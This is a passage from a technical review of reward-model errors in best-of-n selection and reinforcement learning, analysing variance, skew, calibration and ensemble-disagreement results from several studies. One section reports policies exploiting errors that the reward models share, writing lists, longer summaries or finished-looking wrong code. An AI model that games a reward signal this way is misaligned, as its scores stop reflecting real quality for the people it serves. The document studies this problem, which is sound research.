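| | Skywork Qwen 4B | 11 / 7.8 | 1.9 / 6.3 | −1.0 / −1.1 |
| | Skywork Qwen 8B | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 7.5 | −1.2 / −0.89 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | RAMO | −2.1 / −3.2 | 2.0 / 4.3 | −1.6 / −1.3 |
| | RB2 | −0.07 / −1.0 | 0.87 / 1.8 | −1.1 / −0.89 |
| | Skywork Qwen 4B | 17 / 11 | 35 / 22 | 0.03 / 0.39 |
| | Skywork Qwen 8B | 8.3 / 4.7 | 7.1 / 12 | −0.94 / −0.89 |
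| MATH, Pythia-12B | RAMO | −5.4 / −7.3 | 3.7 / 6.9 | −0.38 / −0.41 |
| | RB2 | −3.8 / −5.3 | 2.3 / 2.5 | 0.02 / 0.35 |
| | Skywork Qwen 4B | 5.3 / 1.2 | 17 / 15 | 0.15 / 0.33 |
| | Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.78 / −5.2 | 19 / 20 | −0.20 / 0.30 |

Across all six reward models and these three datasets, correct responses had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations, and incorrect responses had the larger variance in 16. The paper's text lists Skywork Qwen 4B as the exception, but this is true only on the two MATH datasets. On GSM8K, the same reward model had more than three times as much variance on incorrect responses as on correct ones. Llama-3-8B generated the responses for both GSM8K and one of the MATH datasets, so a change of generator does not explain the reversal between them. For a given reward model, which group has the larger variance can therefore depend on the problems.

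The paper does not explain how these figures combine the problems in a dataset, so differences between easy and hard problems may have inflated them. Yano and colleagues also compared the two groups problem by problem, which avoids this difficulty:

| Share of problem instances | Correct responses have the wider spread | Incorrect responses have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses have the higher mean | 18.13% | 70.76% |
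| Incorrect responses have the higher mean | 1.39% | 9.72% |

(The paper reports 70.76%, 1.39% and the row totals, and the other figures are calculated by subtraction.) Incorrect responses had the wider spread in about 80% of instances. This was true in 80% of instances where correct responses had the higher mean and 87% where they had the lower one, so the pattern does not depend on the reward model scoring correct responses higher on average.

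A small part of this may be a statistical artefact, because sample variances from few observations fall below the true variance more often than above it. If a problem has five correct responses and thousands of incorrect ones, and the true variances are equal, the incorrect group will have the larger sample variance 59% of the time. Even best-of-32 was right only about a third of the time on this dataset, so many of the problems probably had few correct responses. This effect is too small to explain a share of 80%, and it reverses on easy problems, where incorrect responses are scarce.

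A more likely reason is that answers can be wrong in more ways than they can be right. The incorrect group can include a sound argument with a slip in the last line, a guess, and an answer that breaks off halfway. A good reward model should score these differently, but when true reward is defined as correctness, all of that variation counts as error, even when it reflects real differences in quality.

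### Why accuracy kept rising anyway

Yano and colleagues tabulate results for four reward models, and overall accuracy rose all the way from n = 32 to n = 8,192 with each of them. It went from 33.5% to 39.5% with Skywork Qwen 8B, and from 31.5% to 34.3% with RB2, the weakest of the four. If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy on the 70.76% of instances in the top-right cell would first rise with n and then fall towards zero.

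A possible explanation is that much of the extra variance comes from incorrect responses with exceptionally low scores, which best-of-n never selects. Judging by the skewness figures, most of the distributions on GSM8K, and on MATH with Llama-3-8B, have a long lower tail. Among incorrect responses, the upper tail was typically about two thirds as long as the lower one.

The explanation needs some care because the scores of correct responses are skewed in the same direction, by about as much. If two groups have the same shape, the one with the wider spread still reaches higher eventually, however skewed that shape is. The skewness changes how far up the range this happens, and the table's means and variances are enough to estimate that point.

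Consider the score that equal shares of the correct and the incorrect responses exceed. Responses above it are right exactly as often as the average response. Further up, they are right less often. If scores in both groups are normal, this point lies z standard deviations above each group's mean, where

z = (mean of correct − mean of incorrect) / (standard deviation of incorrect − standard deviation of correct)

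For RAMO on GSM8K, z is 2.5, which about one response in 150 exceeds. The same calculation works for a left-skewed distribution. The reversed Gumbel distribution is convenient because its skewness of −1.14 is close to many of the measured values. The share of responses above a score x is exp(−exp((x − a)/b)), where a and b follow from the mean and variance, and it shrinks extremely fast as x rises.

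| Reward model and problems | Responses above the break-even score, if normal | If left-skewed |
|---|---|---|
| RAMO, GSM8K | 1 in 150 | 1 in 800,000 |
| RB2, GSM8K | 1 in 120 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 1 in 430 | under 1 in a billion |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, GSM8K | 1 in 1,100 | under 1 in a trillion |
| RAMO, MATH with Llama-3-8B | 1 in 21 | 1 in 120 |
| RB2, MATH with Llama-3-8B | 1 in 90 | 1 in 33,000 |

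The two columns have the same means and variances. If scores were normal, best-of-n would have a problem within the first thousand or so candidates in every row, but if they were left-skewed, only RAMO on MATH would have one within a pool of 10,000. Yano and colleagues also report that accuracy declined particularly often with RAMO.

This calculation treats each dataset as one problem, so the numbers are rough. It shows that the skewness is large enough to explain why accuracy kept rising, and that a variance ratio is little help in predicting best-of-n results without the shape of the upper tail.

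Comparing variances can also hide a risk, as the results for Pythia-12B with Skywork Qwen 8B show. The score variances for correct and incorrect responses are almost equal, but the scores skew slightly downwards for correct responses and slightly upwards for incorrect ones. The upper tail was 0.88 times as long as the lower tail for correct responses and 1.3 times as long for incorrect ones.

### The problems on which accuracy fell

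A rising average can hide problems on which more candidates do harm. Yano and colleagues report separate results for the cases in which they observed such a decline:

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | n = 1,024 | n = 8,192 | Declining problems, n = 32 | n = 1,024 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 32.6% | 36.1% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 33.1% | 36.5% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
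| Skywork Qwen 8B | 33.5% | 37.9% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| RB2 | 31.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

Even on the declining problems, average accuracy before n = 1,024 changed by less than a point for the three Skywork models and fell by 2.7 points for RB2. The steep losses came at larger values of n, which few developers would use.

Some of the late collapse probably comes from the method. A random draw of 8,192 responses from a pool of 10,000 contains the pool's highest-scoring response 82% of the time, so accuracy on a single problem at that n depends mostly on whether that response is right. If a problem counts as declining because its curve ends low, some problems will count only because their top response happened to be wrong.

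Accuracy declines on a non-negligible share of problems. Stopping early can help only on problems where accuracy would otherwise fall. With RB2, a stopping rule that Yano and colleagues tested raised accuracy at n = 8,192 by 5.9 points on the declining problems and by 0.7 points overall. If the rule gained nothing on the other problems, the declining ones must make up at least 12% of the total.

### Sixty-five combinations of task and reward model

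Checking whether the highest-scoring responses are right is a simpler and more direct way to find harmful errors than comparing variances. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks, using the pools of 32 responses per prompt that Frick and colleagues built in 2024. The tasks were MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and MBPP+ (short Python programs checked by unit tests). Each task had about 510 prompts, and the responses were generated by Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

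For each of the 65 combinations, Gui and colleagues took the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt, the top eighth, and subtracted the average correctness of all 32 from theirs. In 59 combinations the difference was positive. The six negative ones were all on MBPP+:

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Top eighth minus average, points | Best n | Fall from best n to n = 32, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
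| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Six of the reward models, almost half, failed on the coding task, and none failed on the other four tasks. Frick and colleagues had already plotted best-of-n curves for MBPP+ that showed over-optimization with many reward models. One of the six models that failed has 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent failure.

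The result doesn't depend much on how many responses count as the top of the range. When Gui and colleagues used the top two, all six differences stayed negative and one combination on GPQA also became negative. With the top eight, five stayed negative and the difference for Eurus rose to +0.3 points. Tied scores were common, but breaking the ties in 202 different ways never changed the sign of any of the six differences. The evidence is weaker for Skywork Llama 8B and InternLM2 1.8B, where the gain from a smaller n on held-out prompts was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

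### Bias or variance in the coding failures

Four of the six reward models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Unequal noise alone cannot explain this, because if errors are normal and average zero on both right and wrong programs, the right program wins more than half of the comparisons, whatever the two variances are. These four models must be systematically biased toward wrong programs, so best-of-n makes results worse from n = 2 onwards.

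A variance explanation is more plausible for Eurus and Skywork Llama 8B, because their accuracy rose slightly at n = 2 before it fell. If half the programs are right and scores are normally distributed within each group, the standard deviation would have to be about 16% larger for wrong programs than for right ones to match Eurus's rank accuracy and its result for the top eighth. Best-of-32 would then be about 7 points less accurate than best-of-2, close to the measured 5.9.

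But this fit describes an average over generators with opposite results. On programs by Llama-3-8B, the eighth that Eurus scored highest was 13.0 points more accurate than average, and on programs by Claude 3 Haiku it was 12.7 points less accurate. From the best n to n = 32, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 17.8 points for Haiku. No single pair of variances fits both generators. For the other five reward models, the top eighth's difference from average also changed sign from one generator to another. A reward model that works on code from one language model may therefore not work on code from another.

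Gui and colleagues compared the high-scoring wrong programs with other wrong responses. The high-scoring ones were about 13% longer and had three more lines. They were slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a docstring (a short description inside the function). They were also 12.8 points more likely to have prose outside the code and 13.3 points less likely to contain examples or assertions. Overall, they looked finished, but these are correlations from a single pool of responses and don't establish what caused the high scores.

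Response length may explain why the trouble was confined to code. The pools come with scores from a deliberately naive model that rewards verbosity. Frick and colleagues found that it ranked only 31% of pairs correctly on MBPP+, compared with 48% to 52% on the other four tasks. Long responses were apparently much more likely to be wrong on MBPP+, while length hardly mattered elsewhere. A reward model that slightly favors long, well-presented answers would then do little damage on most tasks and a lot on this one. If so, the failures come from bias, though an analyst who didn't know about the length effect would mistake it for noise that varies from one response to the next.

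### The shape of the score distribution

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues studied whether reward-model error is heavy-tailed, which is the harmful case in their theory. They had no true rewards, so they examined the tails of the reward scores instead. They argued that if the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, because each score is the sum of the true reward and the error, and a heavy tail in the error would normally appear in that sum.

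The two reward models tested were Starling 7B, one of those that later failed on MBPP+, and a smaller model based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, with a longer lower tail. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier, but the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from its largest values, was still consistent with a light tail.

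Random sampling reveals little about very rare inputs, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary responses. Llama would produce such a sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340), so best-of-n would in practice never encounter it.

Yano and colleagues tested the shapes of score distributions more formally on MATH with Pythia-12B. They fitted nine families of distributions and used the Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a given distribution. For incorrect responses scored by Skywork Qwen 8B, a normal distribution passed in 9% of cases, a skewed normal in 41%, and the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, in 2%. These results support light but lopsided tails, and they are a reason not to take the normal model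 literally even where the average skewness is mild.

Light tails in the overall score distribution don't show that high scores are trustworthy, because the distribution doesn't reveal whether the top scores belong to right or wrong answers. Starling's scores for chat responses looked harmless in 2024, but selecting the best of 32 programs by Starling's score gave accuracy 16.5 points lower than picking one at random. Gui and colleagues tried to predict, from the spread of the highest scores alone, where choosing from fewer candidates would help on held-out prompts. The prediction was no better than guessing, with an AUC (the probability of ranking a case that benefits above one that doesn't) of 0.36. Predictions based on the correctness of the top-scoring eighth reached an AUC of 0.98, and those based on ordinary rank accuracy reached 0.97.

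### How common harmful errors at the top are

In these data, a reward model's top-scoring responses were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations (9%), and those six were concentrated in one kind of task. All six also had a rank accuracy below 54%, so a conventional test on the same task would have detected the problem. In theory, a reward model with 83% rank accuracy can also fail if its errors are largest on bad responses, but this happened in none of the 65 combinations.

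Larger pools of mathematics answers give similar results. Gui and colleagues scored pools of 256 answers with four reward models that were given both the question and the answer. Seven of the eight best-of-n curves peaked before n = 256, and all four GSM8K curves peaked between n = 12 and n = 24. But the curves look more like plateaus than declines, since they fell by at most 0.7 points after the peak and every confidence interval for the fall included zero.

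The 9% rate is not an estimate of the general frequency. Frick and colleagues mostly kept prompts on which 10% to 90% of responses were correct, which leaves out the hardest and easiest ones. All the generators and reward models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The study also had only one coding task, MBPP+, so it is unclear whether the weakness applies to code generally or comes from something particular to that task, such as its relation between length and correctness.

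Pools of 32 responses also cannot reveal errors confined to the extreme top of the score range, because these matter only at much larger n. On the problems where Yano and colleagues observed declines, almost all of the loss with the Skywork models came after n = 1,024, so those problems would have looked safe in a study with 32 responses per prompt.

Pools this small also provide little information about variance within a prompt. If a tenth of 32 responses are right, only about three scores are available for estimating the spread among correct responses. For the same reason, Gui and colleagues did not try to estimate tail shapes from these pools. Their measure, the correctness of the top eighth, shows whether selection at small n does harm, but it does not distinguish a bias towards certain wrong answers from noisier scores for all wrong answers.

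## Measurements of accuracy and disagreement on unfamiliar responses

Researchers can measure a reward model's error on responses unlike its training data by comparing its scores with human preferences or checked answers, which requires labels. They can also train several reward models and compare their scores on the same responses. This needs no new labels, but it measures disagreement, which can be small even when the error is large.

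### Translated and scrambled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an OpenAssistant reward model on human comparisons of English summaries. They created unfamiliar text by translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy and expected calibration error, which groups pairs by the reward model's confidence in its choice and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups.

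| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses reduced the reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by almost 7 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 87% on the English text to about 86% with translated responses.

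Under the constant-variance normal model, this loss of accuracy corresponds to an error variance about 2.5 times as large. But accuracy depends only on the correlation between score and quality, so the same loss could occur if the noise stayed the same and the scores responded more weakly to quality, which would be a systematic error. Translation mistakes may also have obscured real differences between the summaries. The result shows that the reward model ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately, but not that its errors have a larger variance.

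LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Light scrambling of the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. However, a reward model that guesses with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for selecting responses. LeVine and colleagues also acknowledge that the human label may no longer apply once the text is nonsense. Mildly unfamiliar responses are more worrying, and the translated text behaved like text with about 15% of its words scrambled.

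Both responses in each pair were unfamiliar, so the experiment could not test whether unfamiliar responses tend to outscore familiar ones, which also matters for best-of-n. The detector LeVine and colleagues proposed for unfamiliar text has a related weakness. It computes −log(exp S(A) + exp S(B)) for a pair of responses A and B, and treats high values as a sign of unfamiliarity. It separated translated responses from English ones with an AUC of 0.73, but the formula gives high values only when both scores are low. The detector would therefore miss an unfamiliar response whose score is far too high, which is the kind of error best-of-n selects.

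### Overestimated chances of success

A process reward model scores a partly finished solution. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) interpreted the score as the probability that the generator would reach the correct answer. They estimated the true probability by sampling several continuations from each partial solution and counting the correct ones. Their main test used one 7-billion-parameter reward model, six generators, and problems from MATH-500 and the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

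The table uses Park and colleagues' expected calibration error as the average overestimate, which is right if the scores are too high at every level. The spread is the standard deviation of the errors around that average, calculated from their reported mean squared errors.

| Generator | MATH-500, average overestimate | MATH-500, spread | AIME, average overestimate | AIME, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
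| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Moving to harder problems mostly increased bias. The average overestimate rose for five of the six generators and more than tripled for three of them, while the spread changed much less.

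Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimation is worse for weaker generators, which is true on MATH-500 but not on AIME. On AIME, the average overestimate was smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 0.4% of problems per attempt, and largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved 14%. A variant of the measure that weights every score level equally does show larger errors for the weaker generators on AIME. The two measures may differ because the weakest generator's steps are often visibly wrong and get low scores, while the few that score highly are almost all wrong too.

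Some of this bias is unavoidable because the reward model has no information about which generator will continue the solution, so it gives the same partial solution the same score whether the generator is strong or weak. The figures in the paper imply that, given only the question, the reward model estimated at least a 99% chance of success on at least 96% of the MATH-500 problems, but Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of them per attempt.

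Best-of-n can still work well with scores like these, because overestimating every candidate by the same amount doesn't change which one scores highest. R1-Qwen-7B had the largest overestimate on AIME, but best-of-64 still raised its accuracy from 14% to 27% (on only 60 problems). Selection depends on how the errors differ between candidates for the same problem, which the pooled spread in the table doesn't isolate.

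### Generators whose responses score too high

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare responses from two anonymous language models. Its Elo ratings predict how often one model's responses will beat another's. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with the average scores that five reward models gave to each language model's responses to 805 prompts. Language models with higher ratings generally got higher scores, but a few scored far higher than their ratings justified. Those few had all been trained on comparisons between responses, a method called preference optimization.

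The largest discrepancy was for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO compared with GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues took the difference between Gemma's win rate under a reward model and its expected win rate based on Elo. They divided this difference by the expected win rate or the expected loss rate, whichever was larger. The result was 0.64 for one reward model, between 0.51 and 0.55 for three others, and 0.16 for the fifth. For example, if people preferred Gemma's responses 40% of the time, 0.64 would mean that the reward model scored them higher than GPT-4o-mini's 78% of the time.

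This is a bias because it raises the average score of a whole group of responses. To correct it, Zhu and colleagues added a constant to Gemma's scores so that its win rate matched the Elo prediction, then retrained each reward model on the revised comparisons. The worst-affected reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark of chat responses rose by 5.2 points, compared with only 0.2 points when it was retrained on the same responses without the correction.

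A constant bonus for one generator can affect best-of-n only when the pool also includes candidates from other generators. But the bonus may not be constant, because the features that earn it could vary from one response to the next. Zhu and colleagues found that their correction made reward models less sensitive to style, which can differ among a single generator's responses to one prompt.

### A judge that stayed calibrated during training

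Scores do not always become less reliable as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge with about 27 billion parameters to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The judge estimated the probability that each final answer was correct, without access to the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted these probabilities using two parameters, which they fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and then left fixed.

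Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074. A second judge, built on the same model but using its ordinary next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141. The first judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of growing overestimation. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when the answer key provided the reward.

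The result was different when training used only the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed. The judge's average probability was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. The judge still distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.89.

A judge can become overconfident in this way when the share of right answers falls, even if it scores right and wrong answers exactly as before. Suppose its average probability is 0.6 for right answers and 0.225 for wrong ones. If 36% of answers are right, as in the data used to fit the two parameters, the overall average matches the true accuracy of 0.36. If only 17% are right, the average is 0.29, which is too high. By the same reasoning, the judge should be underconfident when right answers are more common than in the fitting data, as it was on the full training set. The share of right answers also fell in the process-reward-model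 study when the problems got harder, which may explain some of the overestimation there.

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each experiment once, with one policy and only on mathematics. Their judge was about 16 times as large as the policy, and both researchers work for the company that built the judge. In separate tests on fixed answers, the judge did worse on code, where only 74% of the answers it gave a probability above 0.9 were correct. Their results show that a judge can stay calibrated through 100 steps of training, but not that ordinary reward models will.

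### Ten reward models trained on the same data

Comparing separately trained reward models shows variance more directly. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with identical settings. The models gave widely different scores to one short answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues attribute such differences to limited preference data and randomness in training.

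A spread in reward models' raw scores can overstate how much they disagree about which response is better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that comparisons leave the zero point for each prompt undetermined, so reward models can differ in their scores and still agree on every ranking. To limit this problem, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

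Banerjee and colleagues then model each score as the true reward plus independent normal noise, with a variance that differs from response to response. Disagreement among ten reward models can support the idea that the variance differs, but not the assumption that the errors average zero, because models with a common error would scatter around the wrong value.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, avoided the zero-point problem by analysing the difference between the two scores in each pair. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each training pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten differences. Most of the standard deviations were small, but their distribution had a long tail. When they sorted the pairs by mean difference, the standard deviation was lowest in the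 middle and rose towards both ends.

The rise in disagreement at the ends is weak evidence that the rankings are unreliable. In one pair, the preferred response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied one. The ten models' score differences for this pair averaged 9.16 points, with a standard deviation of 0.99. In another pair, both responses were similar questions about a running plan, and the differences averaged 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The models disagreed more about the first pair's scores, but there is little doubt that they ranked the refusal higher. If the models' scores differed only by a scaling factor that varied by about 11% between models, that would roughly reproduce the larger standard deviation without changing any ranking.

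Wang and colleagues also compared the human labels on separate validation pairs with GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 agreed with the label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the strongest mean preference for the labelled response, and on 54.4% of pairs with a mean near zero. The reward models therefore appear to disagree most about how much better one response is in some of the cases where it is clearest which response is better. The standard deviations come from training pairs, so they don't measure disagreement on unfamiliar responses.

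### Whether disagreement grows with optimization

For each of three model sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each one five times on preference or factuality data, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

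The reward models disagreed more when Eisenstein and colleagues used one of them for best-of-n selection and the others to evaluate the chosen response. On average, the reward model that chose the response scored it highest, those fine-tuned from the same language model scored it lower, and those fine-tuned from other language models scored it lowest.

Noise of constant variance would produce this order. Suppose true reward has variance 1, and the error has three independent parts. One part is common to all the reward models and has variance 0.5. Another is common to those fine-tuned from the same language model and has variance 0.3. The last is unique to each reward model and has variance 0.2. If everything is normal, selection that raises the chosen model's score by 2 points has these average effects:

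| Measured by | Average increase |
|---|---|
| The reward model used for selection | 2.0 |
| Another fine-tuned from the same language model | 1.8 |
| One fine-tuned from a different language model | 1.5 |
| True reward | 1.0 |

The overestimate is one point, but comparison with a second reward model shows only 0.2 or 0.5 points of it. The gaps between the evaluators in the experiment are therefore evidence that they share errors, not that their errors grow at high scores.

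Eisenstein and colleagues also found that two reward models fine-tuned from different language models chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. In the simulations described earlier, even strongly correlated scores often produced different winners, so this result does not necessarily indicate serious disagreement.

To track disagreement during reinforcement learning, researchers sampled five summaries per prompt after every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training went on, meaning that the reward models disagreed more. It fell most when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak, and it was lowest for reward models fine-tuned from different language models.

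Larger errors could explain the lower rank correlations, but so could range restriction, because training may have made the five summaries more alike in quality. Rank correlations alone cannot distinguish between them. A better test would be to measure how much the score differences between summaries vary across the reward models at each stage of training.

### How well disagreement predicts error

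In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether the reward models in an ensemble disagree most where the ensemble is most wrong. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its preference probabilities as the truth. They trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs, with labels drawn from those probabilities. For each pair, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the ensemble's actual error.

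The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. If disagreement and error are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two randomly chosen pairs, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time. Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which pairs to label, but training on 4,096 comparisons chosen largely this way gave no better accuracy than training on comparisons chosen at random.

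The correlation of 0.36 is weak partly because even a perfect estimate of the variance would predict individual errors only loosely, since a response with a large error variance can still happen to have a small error. If errors are normally distributed, and about two thirds of responses have error standard deviations within a factor of 1.65 of the median, the rank correlation between the true variance and the size of the error is only a little over 0.4.

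Gleave and Irving blame the weak result mainly on a lack of diversity, since every ensemble member started from the same pretrained language model. Later experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues support this explanation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of common methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, also found that model size and initialization mattered most to performance.

### Errors that all members share

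The arithmetic of an ensemble explains why more members don't solve the problem. Suppose the K members of an ensemble share an error b on some response, and member k also has its own independent error uₖ with mean zero and variance v. Subtracting the ensemble's average score from that of member k leaves

Sₖ − average score = uₖ − average of the u's

The shared error b has cancelled, so disagreement estimates only v. The expected squared error of the average score is

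b² + v/K

With five members and v = 1, the typical error of the average is 0.45 if b is 0 and 2.05 if b is 2, but the expected disagreement is the same in both cases. Adding members shrinks v/K, the part of the squared error that can be estimated from disagreement, and leaves b² unchanged.

Models trained on the same comparisons can share errors because they learn from the same mistaken labels and accidental patterns. Models of the same type may also extrapolate in the same way. For example, straight lines fitted separately to a curved relationship would agree closely but share the error caused by ignoring the curve. The regression formula for prediction variance also leaves out this error.

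Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors by training policies with ensembles whose members came from different pretrained language models. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected training responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's responses were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three individual members. In the summarization task, preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but training with the ensemble doubled the length of the policy's summaries. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every ensemble member gave high scores to these changes, so measuring disagreement between members did not reveal the errors.

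Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between preferred and rejected ones but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. If so, disagreement among an ensemble's models is least reliable on unfamiliar responses, where developers most need it.

Using reward models from different developers may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Four of the five reward models that Zhu and colleagues tested greatly overestimated the same generator. The fifth was much closer to the human ratings. Its disagreement with the other four was a useful warning, but a majority vote would still have overestimated the generator.

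An evaluator can also share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those data. PaLM-2's judgements showed more over-optimization than the larger reward model's scores did.

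## How many candidates to draw

If a reward model's errors are worst among its top-scoring responses, there may be a number of candidates beyond which further sampling lowers the true reward. A developer can try to predict that number from the spread of the scores, or measure it on responses whose true rewards are known. (The coverage bounds also imply a value of n, but only for the worst case and from quantities that developers rarely know.)

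### A formula for the turnover

Yano and colleagues derive a prediction for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct responses are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect responses are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n scores is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, because the chance of exceeding x standard deviations shrinks roughly as exp(−x²/2). Setting the highest correct score equal to the highest incorrect one gives

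μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n)

√(2 ln n) = (μc − μw) / (σw − σc)

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

The formula predicts a decline only if correct responses have the higher mean and incorrect responses have the larger spread. A bigger gap in means delays the decline, and a bigger gap in spread makes it start sooner.

Two cases from their measurements give very different values of n*. For RAMO on MATH, with responses by Llama-3-8B, the means are −2.1 and −3.2 and the variances are 2 and 4.3. The standard deviations are 1.41 and 2.07, so the ratio is 1.1/0.66 = 1.67 and n* is about 4. For Skywork Qwen 8B on GSM8K, the means are 6.4 and 2.5 and the variances are 2.2 and 7.5, so the ratio is 3.9/1.26 = 3.11 and n* is about 125.

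Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which incorrect scores catch up, not as the exact best n. The difference can be large. If half the responses are correct and the scores are exactly normal, numerical integration gives these results:

| | RAMO, MATH | Skywork Qwen 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| n* from the formula | 4 | 125 |
| Accuracy at n* | 61% | 76% |
| Actual best n | 4 | about 11 |
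| Accuracy at the best n | 61% | 86% |
| n at which accuracy is back to 50% | about 30 | over 1,000 |

The formula's estimate of the best n has two errors in opposite directions. It uses the point where the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one, but selection has lost most of its benefit by then, so the true crossing comes well after the best n. The formula also puts that crossing too early, because √(2 ln n) overstates the expected maximum (1.67 instead of 1.03 at n = 4). The errors happen to cancel in the first case but not in the second, where a developer who drew 125 candidates would lose 10 points of accuracy.

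A rule of thumb from Gui and colleagues works better here. The value of an extra candidate depends mostly on the calibration curve near u = n/(n + 1), so a peak at quantile u suggests drawing about u/(1 − u) candidates. In the two normal examples, the share of correct responses peaks at the 80th and 92nd percentiles of the score, so the rule gives an n of about 4 and 12, respectively.

### Why the formula is only a rough guide

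The calculation above relies on the formula's main assumption, that scores are normally distributed, but most of the measured distributions have a long lower tail. Although the formula predicts a decline at n = 125 in the Skywork example, there would be no decline at any usable n with the left-skewed shape used earlier for these data.

The formula also treats the two groups as equally large. If a share p of responses is correct, n draws contain about np correct responses and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. In the Skywork example, lowering p from 50% to 5% raises the best n from about 11 to about 30. Yano and colleagues give a version that includes the group sizes and must be solved numerically, but they found that it barely changed the accuracy of their stopping rule.

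Pooling scores across problems causes a larger error in n*, because it may inflate the variances and the exponential magnifies small errors in them. If the variance of incorrect scores within a typical GSM8K problem were 6 instead of 7.5, n* would rise from 125 to about 3,400.

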